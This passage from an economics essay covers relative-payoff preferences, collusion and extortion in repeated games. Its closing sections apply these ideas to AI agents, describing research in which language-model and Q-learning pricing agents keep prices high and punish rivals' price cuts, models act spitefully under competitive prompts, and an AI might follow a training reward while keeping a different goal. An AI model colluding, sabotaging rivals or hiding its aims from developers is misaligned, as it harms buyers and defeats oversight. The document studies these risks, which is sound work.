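σ × payoff when both produce x + (1 − σ) × payoff from x against y.

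The common output y can resist all rare types only if no x gives a higher average payoff than y. An individual that maximizes this average will choose such an output without knowing whom it has met. Alger and Weibull call this type *Homo moralis*. It gives some weight to its own payoff and some to the payoff it would get if the other person acted the same way. The stable weight on the second payoff is σ.

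With two firms in the running example, each firm's stable output is 99/(3 + σ). At σ = 0, this is the Cournot output of 33. At σ = 1/2, each firm produces 28.3 and earns 1,200, and at σ = 1 each produces the collusive output of 24.75. A weight of σ therefore gives the same output as altruism with λ = −σ, but the motive differs. An altruist considers how its action affects the other firm, while *Homo moralis* considers what would happen if both firms acted as it does.

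In this setting, evolution favours moral concern even though this concern does not change how opponents respond. People need only meet others of their own type more often than by chance, for example because children learn from their parents and mostly deal with their neighbours. With random matching in a large population, σ is zero and the stable type is selfish.

### What happens when a whole group becomes more spiteful

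A preference that helps one individual may harm a group in which everyone has it. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, takes preferences as given and examines how payoffs change when all members of a group become slightly more spiteful together. The effect depends on whether their equilibrium is stable, in the sense that each player has an incentive to move back towards it after a small common change in behaviour.

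At a stable equilibrium, more spite lowers the group's total payoff or leaves it unchanged. The four-firm market has a stable equilibrium, so profits fall steadily as all four firms' λ rises. At what Milchtaich calls a definitely unstable equilibrium, a small change gives players an incentive to move further away. More spite raises the group's payoff at such an equilibrium, provided that the equilibrium changes gradually as spite increases.

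Milchtaich gives an example of a market with two identical firms, no production costs and a curved demand function. When both firms maximize ordinary profit, the market has a stable equilibrium in which each firm produces about 1.3 units and an unstable one in which each produces about 3.9. If both firms adopt a relative weight of just 0.01, output at the stable equilibrium rises to 1.7 and profits fall by 28 per cent. At the unstable equilibrium, output falls to 2.5 and profits rise by more than half.

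The reason is that near the unstable equilibrium, an increase in one firm's output makes the other want to increase its own by even more. Equilibrium outputs are therefore lower when spite gives both firms an extra reason to produce. But firms starting at the old equilibrium would not move to the new one, because they would first respond to greater spite by producing more, which would take them further away from it. The higher profits at unstable equilibria are therefore a poor reason to expect spiteful groups to prosper.

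## Whether relative maximizers can collude or cooperate over time

When the four firms meet only once, they cannot keep output at the collusive 12.375 units each, because any of them could earn more by producing more. Firms that meet in the same market year after year can restrict output without a contract, as long as each expects to lose more from its rivals' later reaction than it would gain by cheating.

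The simplest such reaction is a grim trigger. Every firm produces the collusive output until one deviates, and then they all return to the one-period equilibrium for good. Whether this threat is strong enough depends on how much firms care about the future, which economists measure with the discount factor δ. A payoff of 100 next period is worth 100δ now, or 90 if δ = 0.9. A payoff of 100 in every period from the next one onwards is worth 100 × δ/(1 − δ), or 900 for the same δ. The discount factor is lower when interest rates are high or when the market may soon disappear.

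### How patient the firms must be

A profit maximizer that deviates raises its profit from 612.6 to 957.1 for one period, a gain of 344.6. From then on it earns 392.0 instead of 612.6, a loss of 220.5 per period. Deviating does not pay if

220.5 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 344.6,

which requires a δ of at least 0.61.

Firms with a relative weight λ make the same comparison, but with their full objective instead of profit alone. In the four-firm market, the minimum discount factor works out as

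(5 − λ)² / [(5 − λ)² + 16(1 − λ)].

| λ | Objective under collusion | Objective when deviating | Objective after the return to equilibrium | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 612.6 | 957.1 | 392.0 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 306.3 | 775.3 | 121.0 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 61.3 | 643.6 | 5.8 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 612.6 | 0 | 1 |

If a period lasts a year and firms discount the future only because of interest, profit maximizers can collude at interest rates of up to 64 per cent. This limit falls to 40 per cent at λ = 0.5 and 9.5 per cent at λ = 0.9.

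Guigou and de Lamirande (2015), in *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, find that relative pay has two opposing effects on collusion. It makes deviating more attractive, because deviating also hurts rivals, but it makes the punishment worse, because the competition that follows is fiercer. In the four-firm market the first effect is stronger. As λ rises from 0 to 0.5, the gain from deviating grows from 344.6 to 469.0. Profit during the punishment falls from 392.0 to 242.0, but a firm whose objective counts rivals' profits negatively also values collusion less, so its loss per period from the punishment shrinks from 220.5 to 185.3.

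Matsumura and Matsushima (2012), in *Competitiveness and Stability of Collusive Behavior*, also find that a higher relative weight makes collusion less stable. They contrast this with the usual comparison between Cournot and Bertrand duopolies, where collusion is less stable under Cournot even though competition is milder. With two profit-maximizing firms and identical goods, the minimum δ needed to sustain collusion is 0.53 when the firms choose quantities and 0.50 when they set prices. Tougher competition can therefore make a cartel more stable if it comes from price setting, or less stable if it comes from the firms' objectives.

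At λ = 1, no discount factor below 1 can sustain collusion. Relative payoffs always sum to zero, so the firms cannot gain jointly by colluding. Harsher punishment would not help, because a firm that produces 24.75 units never earns less than its rivals' average, whatever they produce. A firm can therefore deviate for one period, take a lead of 612.6, and keep all of it by producing 24.75 units in every later period.

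The thresholds in the table apply only to full collusion. When λ is below 1, firms with any concern for the future can sustain some restraint, because a small cut below equilibrium output raises everyone's profit noticeably but creates very little temptation to cheat. With δ = 0.5, profit maximizers using grim triggers can hold output at 14.0 units and earn 602 each. At λ = 0.5, firms can hold it at 16.5 and earn 543, more than twice the 242 they would earn if they played only once. Patient firms may still fail to find such an arrangement, as the laboratory markets with four sellers showed over 1,200 periods.

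### Paying managers to prevent collusion

The American economist Carl Lundgren proposed in 1996 to use relative pay against cartels. His patent, *Method and Apparatus for Preventing Oligopoly Collusion* (Lundgren 2006), which he first applied for in 1988, describes a scheme in which a manager's pay rises with the firm's profit minus a weighted average of its rivals' profits. In the four-firm market, a manager would then receive the same pay at the collusive price of 50.5 as at the competitive price of 1. Authorities would not need to prove a conspiracy, which is difficult when firms keep prices high without communicating.

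Croson and Schinnar (2005), in *Managerial Incentives and Competition*, ran a laboratory Cournot duopoly. Subjects could sustain collusion when their pay depended on their own firm's profit, but pay based on relative profit drove the market to the competitive outcome.

Owners have little reason to adopt such contracts. Owners in the four-firm market would settle at the λ of about 0.66 found earlier, which raises the minimum δ only to 0.78. A regulator would therefore probably have to impose the proposal and stop owners from undoing it with other rewards. Lundgren also recognizes that pricing at marginal cost causes losses in industries where average cost falls with output, so these industries would need subsidies.

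Relative pay also has to cover the whole industry to prevent collusion. Suppose one manager in a two-firm version of the running market has λ = 1 and the other has λ = 0. Without collusion, their firms earn 1,225.1 and 612.6. If they cut total output to the collusive 49.5 and give the first firm two thirds of it, the firms earn 1,633.5 and 816.8. Both managers gain, because the first manager's lead and the second firm's profit each rise from 612.6 to 816.8. By Guigou and de Lamirande's formula, this agreement needs a δ of only 0.57, whereas two managers with λ = 0.5 would need 0.61. More generally, they find that unequal weights make collusion easier when the average weight stays the same. Unequal weights are also normal in practice. In data they cite on 494 large American firms in 2007, 34 per cent used relative pay, and the share of performance pay that depended on it ranged from 10 to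 100 per cent.

Evidence from actual cartels raises a further doubt. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, report that cartel members are more likely than other firms to use relative pay, and that firms are more likely to drop it within a year of their cartel's end. They argue that relative pay encourages managers to sabotage rivals even when this hurts their own firm, and that cartel members can use it to judge managers with less of this harm because a cartel restrains sabotage. This shows that relative pay is poor evidence that firms are competing, though it does not refute Lundgren, whose argument requires pay to depend entirely on profit relative to firms in the same industry.

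Managers also care about how hard they work. If competing managers all put in less effort and their firms' profits fall equally, their relative pay stays the same and they gain leisure. Lundgren raises this problem when he discusses tournaments, in which agents compete for rank. Relative pay can therefore remove managers' reason to fix prices but still leave them a reason to agree to work less.

### Forcing an unequal share

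The prisoner's dilemma reduces the problem of collusion to two players with two actions. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting is best for both a profit maximizer and a relative maximizer.

In a repeated game, a player can respond to earlier rounds. Game theorists call a strategy a rival if its average payoff is never below the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. Always defecting is one example, but two players who both do this average only 1 each. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered rival strategies that can earn much more. They called them extortionate because a player using one gives the opponent a reason to cooperate but takes most of the gain.

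Suppose a player wants its surplus, meaning its payoff above the 1 from mutual defection, to be three times its opponent's. After each round it takes its own surplus and subtracts three times the opponent's. It then chooses its next move with these probabilities:

| Last round | Own surplus | Opponent's surplus | Own minus 3 × opponent's | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 22/26 |
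| Only the opponent defected | −1 | 4 | −13 | 13/26 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column determines the last one. After cooperating, the extortioner switches to defection with probability 4/26 or 13/26, and after defecting it switches back with probability 7/26 or 0. Over a long game, it must switch about equally often in each direction, so the numbers in the fourth column average zero. This means the extortioner's surplus is three times the opponent's.

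An opponent that always cooperates gets 1.91 on average, and the extortioner gets 3.73. If the opponent cooperates at random half the time, the averages are 1.52 and 2.56, and if it never cooperates, both get 1. An opponent interested only in its own payoff therefore does best by cooperating every time. Press and Dyson prove that remembering more of the game does not help the opponent avoid extortion.

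The opponent can still refuse to cooperate, hoping the extortioner will change its strategy. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Relative preferences make refusal more attractive, so extortion works best against players who do not mind earning less than the extortioner. Each additional point the opponent earns brings the extortioner three, so an opponent with a relative weight above one third prefers mutual defection even if the extortioner never gives in.

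Experiments with people have given conflicting results. In an early experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated with extortionate programs only half as often as with generous ones, so the generous programs earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports that extortionate programs earned more, and suggests that participants in the earlier experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn.

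### Why extortion rarely spreads

An extortioner does well against cooperators but badly against another extortioner, because each holds the other's surplus at zero. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) shows that this prevents extortion from taking over except in very small populations.

Suppose a population of N players consists of one newcomer and N − 1 extortioners, who each demand three times their opponent's surplus, and everyone plays everyone else. If the newcomer gets an average surplus of 0.5, each extortioner gets 1.5 from the newcomer and nothing from its other N − 2 opponents. Its average surplus is therefore 1.5/(N − 1), which is less than 0.5 when N exceeds 4. This agrees with Schaffer's condition, because selection in pairwise games gives rivals a weight of 1/(N − 1), and players accept a threefold demand only if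 that weight is below one third.

Hilbe and colleagues also simulated populations in which new players could use any strategy based only on the previous round. Selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In larger populations, players mostly adopted strategies close to "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Extortioners still helped cooperation start. Because they do as well as unconditional defectors in a population of defectors, they can become common by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then replace them.

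*From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) finds that evolution can also favour generosity. When cooperation breaks down, a generous player falls further below the cooperative payoff than its opponent does. For example, if the cooperative payoff is 3 and the generous player's shortfall is three times its opponent's, an opponent that gets 2.5 leaves the generous player with 1.5. A generous player earns less than any opponent that does not cooperate fully, but it does well in a large population because it gets 3 from players like itself.

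Extortion is more likely to succeed between two separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts that each interact with their own symbionts, the smaller organisms living inside them. Neither side could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed, but when the symbionts evolved faster, the hosts eventually extorted them and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Slow change commits the hosts to their strategy, much as a contract that is hard to alter commits the owner of a firm. A host that adapted quickly would start to exploit its cooperative symbionts by always defecting, and the symbionts would stop cooperating.

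### When no opponent can beat tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat repeats the opponent's last action. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can get 5 points ahead by defecting against it once. To gain another 5 points, the opponent must first cooperate while tit-for-tat is defecting, which gives back the original 5.

Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, ask in which symmetric two-player games this protection holds. They call a strategy essentially unbeatable if an opponent's total lead can never exceed the largest lead possible in a single period. Tit-for-tat has this property exactly when the lead in each period has the form

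f(own action) − f(other player's action)

for some function f. Games of this kind belong to the class of exact potential games. Against tit-for-tat, the other player's action is always the opponent's previous one, so each f the opponent gains in one period it loses in the next. Only the last and the first terms remain in the total. All symmetric games with two actions qualify, as does the two-player version of the minimum-effort game.

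A Cournot duopoly with linear demand also qualifies, with f equal to 99 × output − output², but only if demand stays linear even where that makes the price negative. In the laboratory market the price cannot fall below zero, and an opponent can exploit tit-for-tat by repeatedly producing 70, 90 and then 20 units. The opponent's profit minus tit-for-tat's is 450, −20 and 70 in those periods, so its total lead grows by 500 every three periods without limit. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the exact form of the game.

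Tit-for-tat cannot earn more than its opponent either. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) shows that in these games it is one of Press and Dyson's zero-determinant strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is the one with an extortion factor of 1, so both players earn the same average payoff.

### Strategies that cooperate and never fall behind

A partner strategy, as distinct from a rival, cooperates fully with its own kind, and its opponent can match the cooperative payoff only if both players earn it. Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival if the game goes on forever and only average payoffs matter. But it cannot correct mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 instead of 3 until another mistake occurs.

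Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, used a supercomputer to look for better combinations among strategies that remember three rounds. A tiny fraction turned out to be "friendly rivals", which cooperate with each other and never earn less than any opponent. One of them, CAPRI, follows five rules:

- Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
- Accept punishment after defecting by mistake.
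- Punish an opponent's defection by defecting once.
- Return to cooperation when there is a chance.
- Defect in all other cases.

Murase and Baek argue that friendly rivals can resist other strategies in a population of any size. A deviant cannot earn more than the friendly rival it faces, and two players together cannot average more than 6, so the deviant gets at most 3. If it gets 2.5, for example, each friendly rival gets at least 2.5 against it and 3 against every other friendly rival. The deviant therefore never earns more than the friendly rivals, even in a population of two, where selection depends entirely on relative payoff.

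This idea also works in larger groups. *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies* (2022) defines an unbeatable strategy for many players as one that never earns less than any other player. It cites examples from repeated public-goods games in which such strategies also achieve full cooperation.

A strategy that resists every opponent may not earn the most against a varied set of them. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* (December 2025) used learning programs to find a strategy that remembers two rounds. This strategy outperforms a wide range of opponents in pairwise games and makes evolving populations more cooperative.

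Friendly rivalry requires players to value the distant future as much as the present. If they discount the future at all, a relative maximizer can defect against a cooperator in the first round, gain a lead of 5, and keep it by defecting forever. A strategy that never falls behind must therefore never be the first to cooperate, so it cannot be a partner. With a grim trigger in this prisoner's dilemma, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.50 at λ = 0 and 0.78 at λ = 0.5, and no δ below 1 is enough at λ = 1. Without discounting, pure relative maximizers can cooperate because a single lead has no effect on the long-run average, but they gain nothing from cooperating.

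## What the theory predicts for populations of AI agents

Companies are beginning to let AI agents set prices, bid in auctions and negotiate. These agents are programs that pursue a goal without a person approving each step, and many now run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. An agent has no built-in preference about its rivals' payoffs, but it may come to act as if it had one because someone tells it to beat them, its developer selects agents by rank, it copies the best performer, or its owner wants to show rivals that it will not back down.

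### Instructions to beat rivals

Instructing an agent to beat its rivals works like a positive λ, so in the four-firm market it should raise output above the Cournot level. The prediction fails if the agent cannot affect its rivals' payoffs, does not know how its actions affect them, or responds to the instruction by changing only what it says, not what it does.

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) tested strategies that language models wrote for the repeated prisoner's dilemma when told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. With ChatGPT-4o, the cooperative and neutral strategies earned about as much as mutual cooperation would. The aggressive strategies reduced their own payoff but reduced the opponent's more, so the instruction alone produced spiteful behaviour. In a noisy version of the game, the aggressive strategies did worse than the others whatever the opponent's attitude.

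In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models discuss a task over several rounds. In the competitive version, they told each model that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". Another model scored the answers for exaggeration, personal attacks, alarmist language and flattery. In the table, quality is the proportion of correct answers on factual questions and a factual accuracy score on the other two tasks.

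| Task | Quality, ordinary debate | Quality, contest | Competitive language, ordinary debate | Competitive language, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Open research questions | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.18 |

Competitive language rose most on tasks with no clearly right answer. A judge who commented on the quality of each proposal reduced such language on every task, for example from 1.18 to 0.71 on the essays, but accuracy on factual questions then fell to 0.10. The contest prompt introduced a comparison with rivals and a threat of removal at the same time. A version that threatened to remove any model below a fixed standard would show how much the comparison matters.

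Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, measured the willingness to give up points more directly. They had eight models choose from menus that gave points to themselves and another model. The last column of the table shows which λ would lead an agent to pick each option on one of these menus.

| Own points | Other model's points | Own lead | Best choice if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
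| 5 | 7 | −2 | below 0.17 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 | 0.67 to 0.75 |
| −1 | −6 | 5 | above 0.75 |

Some models gave up points to reduce the other model's advantage, while others maximized their own points. When asked directly, most denied caring how their points compared with the other model's. The points could not be exchanged for anything, the other model's choice was hypothetical, and the prompts stated whether the model was ahead or behind. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to a cue about status, and they may act differently when real money is at stake.

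### Selection by rank

A leaderboard can select for harming rivals even if it ranks agents only by their own profit. In the earlier example, an agent that produces 24.75 units in a market with three that produce 19.8 earns more than they do, so it ranks first. If an evaluator instead tests each agent in a separate copy of the market, always against three rivals that produce 19.8, the aggressive agent still earns 367.5, but an agent that produces 19.8 earns 392.0 and ranks first.

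Ranking agents within one market applies Schaffer's condition and favours Walrasian output, whereas ranking them across separate copies of the market, against the same opponents, applies the Nash condition and favours Cournot output. Ranking agents across random groups drawn from a large pool gives almost the same result as using separate copies, because the weight on rivals' payoffs shrinks as the pool grows. Keeping every agent that reaches a fixed score, instead of selecting by rank, also avoids favouring Walrasian output.

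The same distinction applies to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method of training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used GRPO to train small models to set prices in a two-firm market, comparing each run's reward with the average of a group of eight runs. The runs take place in separate copies of the market, where an agent in one cannot lower the scores in another, so the comparison does not reward harm to rivals despite the method's name. When each model trained against copies of itself, prices settled near the Nash level, as the theory predicts for this kind of comparison.

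Few experiments change the reward from absolute to relative and keep everything else the same. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that selection on relative performance could favour aggression and spitefulness, but notes that it is still largely unknown whether agents rewarded this way are more prone to conflict.

*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports an experiment close to what is needed, though its agents are much simpler programs than language models. Two oil refineries bid for 15,000 pollution permits, sold in five lots of 3,000. The higher bidder wins each lot and pays the other's bid. Each refinery uses Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The experimenters changed only the reward, keeping even the random seed the same.

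| Reward | Average price per permit |
|---|---|
| The two refineries' joint profit | $0 |
| Own profit | $100 |
| Own profit minus the other's | about $550, with continuing swings |

This happens because the loser's bid sets the price the winner pays. A refinery that cares only about its own profit gains nothing by raising a bid that will lose anyway, but one rewarded for its profit lead over its rival gains a dollar for every extra dollar the rival pays. At $550, the refineries together pay about $8.25 million for the permits, compared with $1.5 million at $100.

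The result agrees with the theory, but it comes from one pair of learners and one seed. The $550 price is also below the roughly $750 that the refineries would pay if each bid what the lot on sale was worth to it at the time. In this market, the relative reward mostly undid the low bidding that the refineries learned without it.

The results of selection can differ between language models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents faced a repeated social dilemma and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude populations cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60 per cent. The experiment had no version that selected on absolute success, so it cannot show what selection on relative success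 contributed.

Models also differ greatly before any such selection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rates changed unpredictably between versions of a model. Payoffs alone therefore predict poorly how a particular model will play, even if they show which behaviour selection would favour.

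*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that fears of domineering AI rest on a false comparison with natural selection, because people select AI systems for usefulness, which makes them submissive and prone to flattery rather than eager to outdo anyone. This objection is good when usefulness does not depend on rivals, as with an assistant that summarizes documents. It is weaker for an agent that trades, bids or litigates, because its user may measure its usefulness by how far it beats the other side.

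### Copying the best performer and making commitments

Agents that copy the highest earner in their own market should reach Walrasian output under the conditions given earlier: similar costs, visible profits, comparisons within one period, and rare, independent mistakes. They should settle at Cournot output if they instead copy counterparts in other markets.

The prediction also depends on what AI agents copy, as well as whom they copy. An operator can copy a successful rival's prompt, program or underlying model, and so adopt its whole rule of behaviour instead of just its output level. Ding and colleagues found that Cournot output can survive when firms choose between two rules. They contrast this with a 2021 model by Juang and Sabourian that allows many more. In that model, players meet in random groups and are drawn only to rules that did better than the alternatives in every period and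 match. If the available rules are varied enough, the outcome is the one that gives the worst-off player the highest possible payoff, which in a Cournot market is collusion.

Shared models also undermine the assumption that agents make mistakes independently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that a few similar models will power many agents. Suppose all four firms use the same model, and an update cuts each firm's output from 24.75 to 12.375. Each firm's profit rises from zero to 612.6, and no firm stays at the old output, where it would earn more than the others and be imitated. If mistakes were independent, all four firms would have to switch to the same lower output by mistake at the same time.

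If all four owners use their agents to commit, the theory predicts a λ of 0.66, the same as in the earlier delegation result. As before, rivals must know the agent's objective, believe it will last and respond by yielding. An owner could publish an agent's code for rivals to test, which is hard to do with a manager's temperament, but could just as easily replace the agent in secret.

Rivals may not need an announcement if they can learn from experience. Tran and Yu trained models against a program that copied the models' last price. The models learned to keep their price near the monopoly level, because undercutting led to lower prices in the next period. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that AI systems that can bind themselves could make agreements more trustworthy, but could also use this ability for extortion.

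### Which unit the comparison uses

The number of AI agents in a market can be a misleading measure of competition. Suppose two developers each run two of the four firms, and each uses one policy, or rule for choosing output, for both of its firms. The figures below are illustrative calculations from the market's profit formula, not experimental results.

| What each policy maximizes | Total output | Price | Total profit | Consumer surplus |
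|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all four firms, total profit | 49.5 | 50.5 | 2,450 | 1,225 |
| Two developers, each its own total profit | 66 | 34 | 2,178 | 2,178 |
| Four separate firms, each its own profit | 79.2 | 20.8 | 1,568 | 3,136 |
| Two developers, each its lead over the other | 99 | 1 | 0 | 4,901 |

A developer that maximizes the total profit of its two firms accounts for the fact that extra output at one lowers the other's profit. The market therefore behaves like one with two sellers, and total output is 66. If selection favours the developer with the larger profit lead over the other, each developer produces 49.5 across its two firms and total output is 99. If users instead compare each developer with developers in other markets, whose profits it cannot affect, total output returns to 66.

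Partial comparison has an intermediate effect. With a weight of λ on the other developer's profit, total output is 198/(3 − λ). At λ = 0.5 this is 79.2, the same as with four independent firms, so this weight exactly offsets the loss of competition from having two developers instead of four.

Four firms that share a policy produce a total output of 49.5 only if the developer chooses that policy for its effect on all four firms' profits. If training instead credits each copy with only its own firm's profit and treats the other copies as rivals, the predicted output is 79.2, in line with the near-Nash prices in Tran and Yu's self-play. If training rewards each firm only for its lead over the others, every output level that all four firms share scores zero, so the reward does not favor any of these levels over another.

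A shared policy can lower profits. In *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling* (2024), firms that had to share a policy earned less in total than firms free to learn their own, because the independent firms settled into different market niches. The four-firm market has no niches, since all its firms sell the same good.

### When harmful behaviour becomes a lasting preference

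An agent that harms rivals during training may stop once the harm no longer benefits it. Nicolas Macé, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk see a greater danger in an agent that comes to value the harm for its own sake. They argue that preferences tend to last longer than other learned behaviour because agents generally act to preserve them. If so, reducing spite could prevent some destructive conflicts even if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended.

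They describe four ways in which training could produce such a preference:

- It may serve as a commitment, if opponents give way to an agent they expect to fight at any cost.
- It may closely match what earns a high score, for example when developers keep whichever agent does best in a shared environment.
- An agent may pick it up from people whose choices it imitates, such as people who retaliate when it does them no good.
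- An agent may extend a limited habit too far, as people do when they take more revenge than deterrence requires.

If all agents cooperate to avoid triggering a grim-trigger punishment, none of them defects during training, so training never penalizes an excessively harsh punishment.

Macé and colleagues propose scoring agents on absolute performance, rewarding them partly for benefiting others, and searching for situations that provoke spite so that developers can penalize it. They also propose filtering spiteful examples out of human data, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and removing environments with strategic substitutes, where a reputation for toughness makes others yield.

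Ranking agents by their absolute profits still rewards harm to rivals if they all compete in the same market. Evaluating each agent in a separate copy of the market, or against a fixed profit standard, would avoid this.

The case against zero-sum games is less clear. In a two-player zero-sum game, the opponent's payoff is always the negative of one's own, so the objective becomes

own payoff − λ × opponent's payoff = (1 + λ) × own payoff.

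Every λ above −1 therefore leads to the same choices, so training on such games cannot distinguish a selfish agent from a spiteful one and favours neither. But a market that rewards an agent for its lead favours spite, because a selfish agent scores worse there. Changing how developers score agents in markets and negotiations therefore seems more urgent than removing games like chess. Giving up zero-sum games could also slow progress in other skills. *SPIRAL* (2025), for example, uses self-play on such games to train language models to reason.

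Macé and colleagues have doubts about making AI agents less spiteful. Agents should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, and it is hard to tell useful punishment from spite. Developers may reject changes that make their systems less competitive. A less spiteful AI could also receive worse offers from ruthless opponents, although Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small because opponents may not know how spiteful an AI is.

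Macé and colleagues' greatest doubt is whether anyone can shape the goals of an AI whose training has otherwise failed. If final goals depend heavily on what an AI learns early on, developers would have to predict which early motives survive. If final goals do not depend heavily on early learning, a better scoring rule helps only if the AI adopts something like the rule as its goal, rather than just following it during training while keeping a different goal. Macé and colleagues are not confident that their approach will work, but they consider it moderately more likely to help than to harm.

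Tran and Yu's results show that an agent's competitive behaviour in training can reveal little about its aims. A small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, learned to charge half a unit above cost, close to the Nash markup of 0.47. When the experimenters multiplied all prices by ten, the model still added half a unit, although the Nash markup was now 4.7, so it had learned a fixed markup rather than how to maximize profit. Larger models may generalize better, which could be beneficial or harmful.

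A similar test could separate habits from aims in the four-firm market. Suppose training on relative profit has taught an agent to produce 24.75, and its three rivals now produce 19.8 each. An agent that has learned a fixed number will still produce 24.75, one that maximizes its lead will produce 29.7, and one that maximizes profit will produce 19.8. If the developer starts rewarding profit alone and the agent still produces 29.7 after it has had time to adapt, that would be better evidence of a lasting preference than its behavior under the old reward.

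### Why profit-seeking algorithms can reach high prices

Much of the research on pricing algorithms concerns the opposite problem. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that two Q-learning programs, each rewarded only for its own profit, could learn to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. Each program chose among 15 prices and remembered only the last period's prices, but even in this small market, each needed a table of 3,375 estimated values (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, *Beyond Human Intervention*, 2025).

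Later work has reproduced the result. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that average profits in 100 simulated markets first fell towards the competitive level and then rose well above it. To test whether such programs punish cheating, Tran and Yu copied a market in progress and forced one program to cut its price in the copy. The other program responded by cutting its price 1.3 times as much, and the cheater lost money. This meets the usual definition of collusion, which requires a threat that makes cheating unprofitable.

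However, high prices are not inevitable. Grondin and colleagues find that it is difficult for all agents to earn more than the competitive profit when their learning settings differ, as they probably would between rival companies. The result can also differ when agents choose quantities instead of prices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a simulated two-firm Cournot market in which independent Q-learners produced 2.95 units each, close to the Nash output of 3. The collusive output was 2.25 and the Walrasian output was 4.5.

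Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents based on language models kept prices above the competitive level. They inferred that the agents punished price cuts, partly from how one firm's price followed the other's and partly from what the models wrote. Tran and Yu object that prices can move together even if each firm only chooses its most profitable response. In their market, such a firm would match 29 to 44 per cent of a rival's price cut. Of nine language models they tested without further training, only GPT-5.2 punished a cut, by matching it in full. In many of the other cases, high prices came from crude rules, such as settling on particular numbers regardless of the currency unit.

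Training against different opponents can produce the same prices for different reasons. Tran and Yu trained some models against a rival that kept undercutting them. These models learned to match its cuts, in some cases closely enough to enforce high prices when they later faced copies of themselves. Models trained against a program that copied their last price also kept prices high with their own copies, but did not punish undercutting. An observer who saw only prices and profits could not tell the two markets apart.

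Earning more than its rivals does not show that an agent is trying to maximize relative payoff. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), language models often earned more than standard learning programs, in one case by usually charging less. In another case, a language model earned 63 per cent of industry profit against a rival that kept trying prices across the whole range. Both results are consistent with an agent that pursues only its own profit.

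These findings do not contradict the theory of relative payoff, because the agents sought absolute profit, and patient agents with that goal can sustain collusion. The theory predicts that the same agents would have no reason to collude if training rewarded only their lead over the others. The permit auction supports this prediction for two simple learners. Researchers could test it on language models by training two groups in the same pricing market, one on own profit and the other on own profit minus the rival's, and then using Tran and Yu's method to see how each group responds to price cuts.

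### Where the losses go

Macé and colleagues recommend scoring agents on their absolute payoffs to discourage spite, but this leaves agents a reason to collude. Scoring them on relative payoffs removes that reason but rewards them for harming each other. Which method is better depends on who benefits when the agents' payoffs fall.

In the market with two developers, switching from maximizing own profit to maximizing relative profit costs the developers 2,178 and benefits buyers by 2,723. In the earlier two-player contest for a prize of 100, the same change raises total spending from 50 to 100, and the players' loss may benefit no one. A single owner of all the agents would spend almost nothing in that contest.

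Relative objectives are more dangerous still when agents can destroy resources. Suppose two agents must divide 100, and a fight would cost each of them 20 and give each an even chance of taking everything. Each can expect 30 from fighting. An agent with relative weight λ therefore accepts a share only if it is at least

(30 + 70λ)/(1 + λ).

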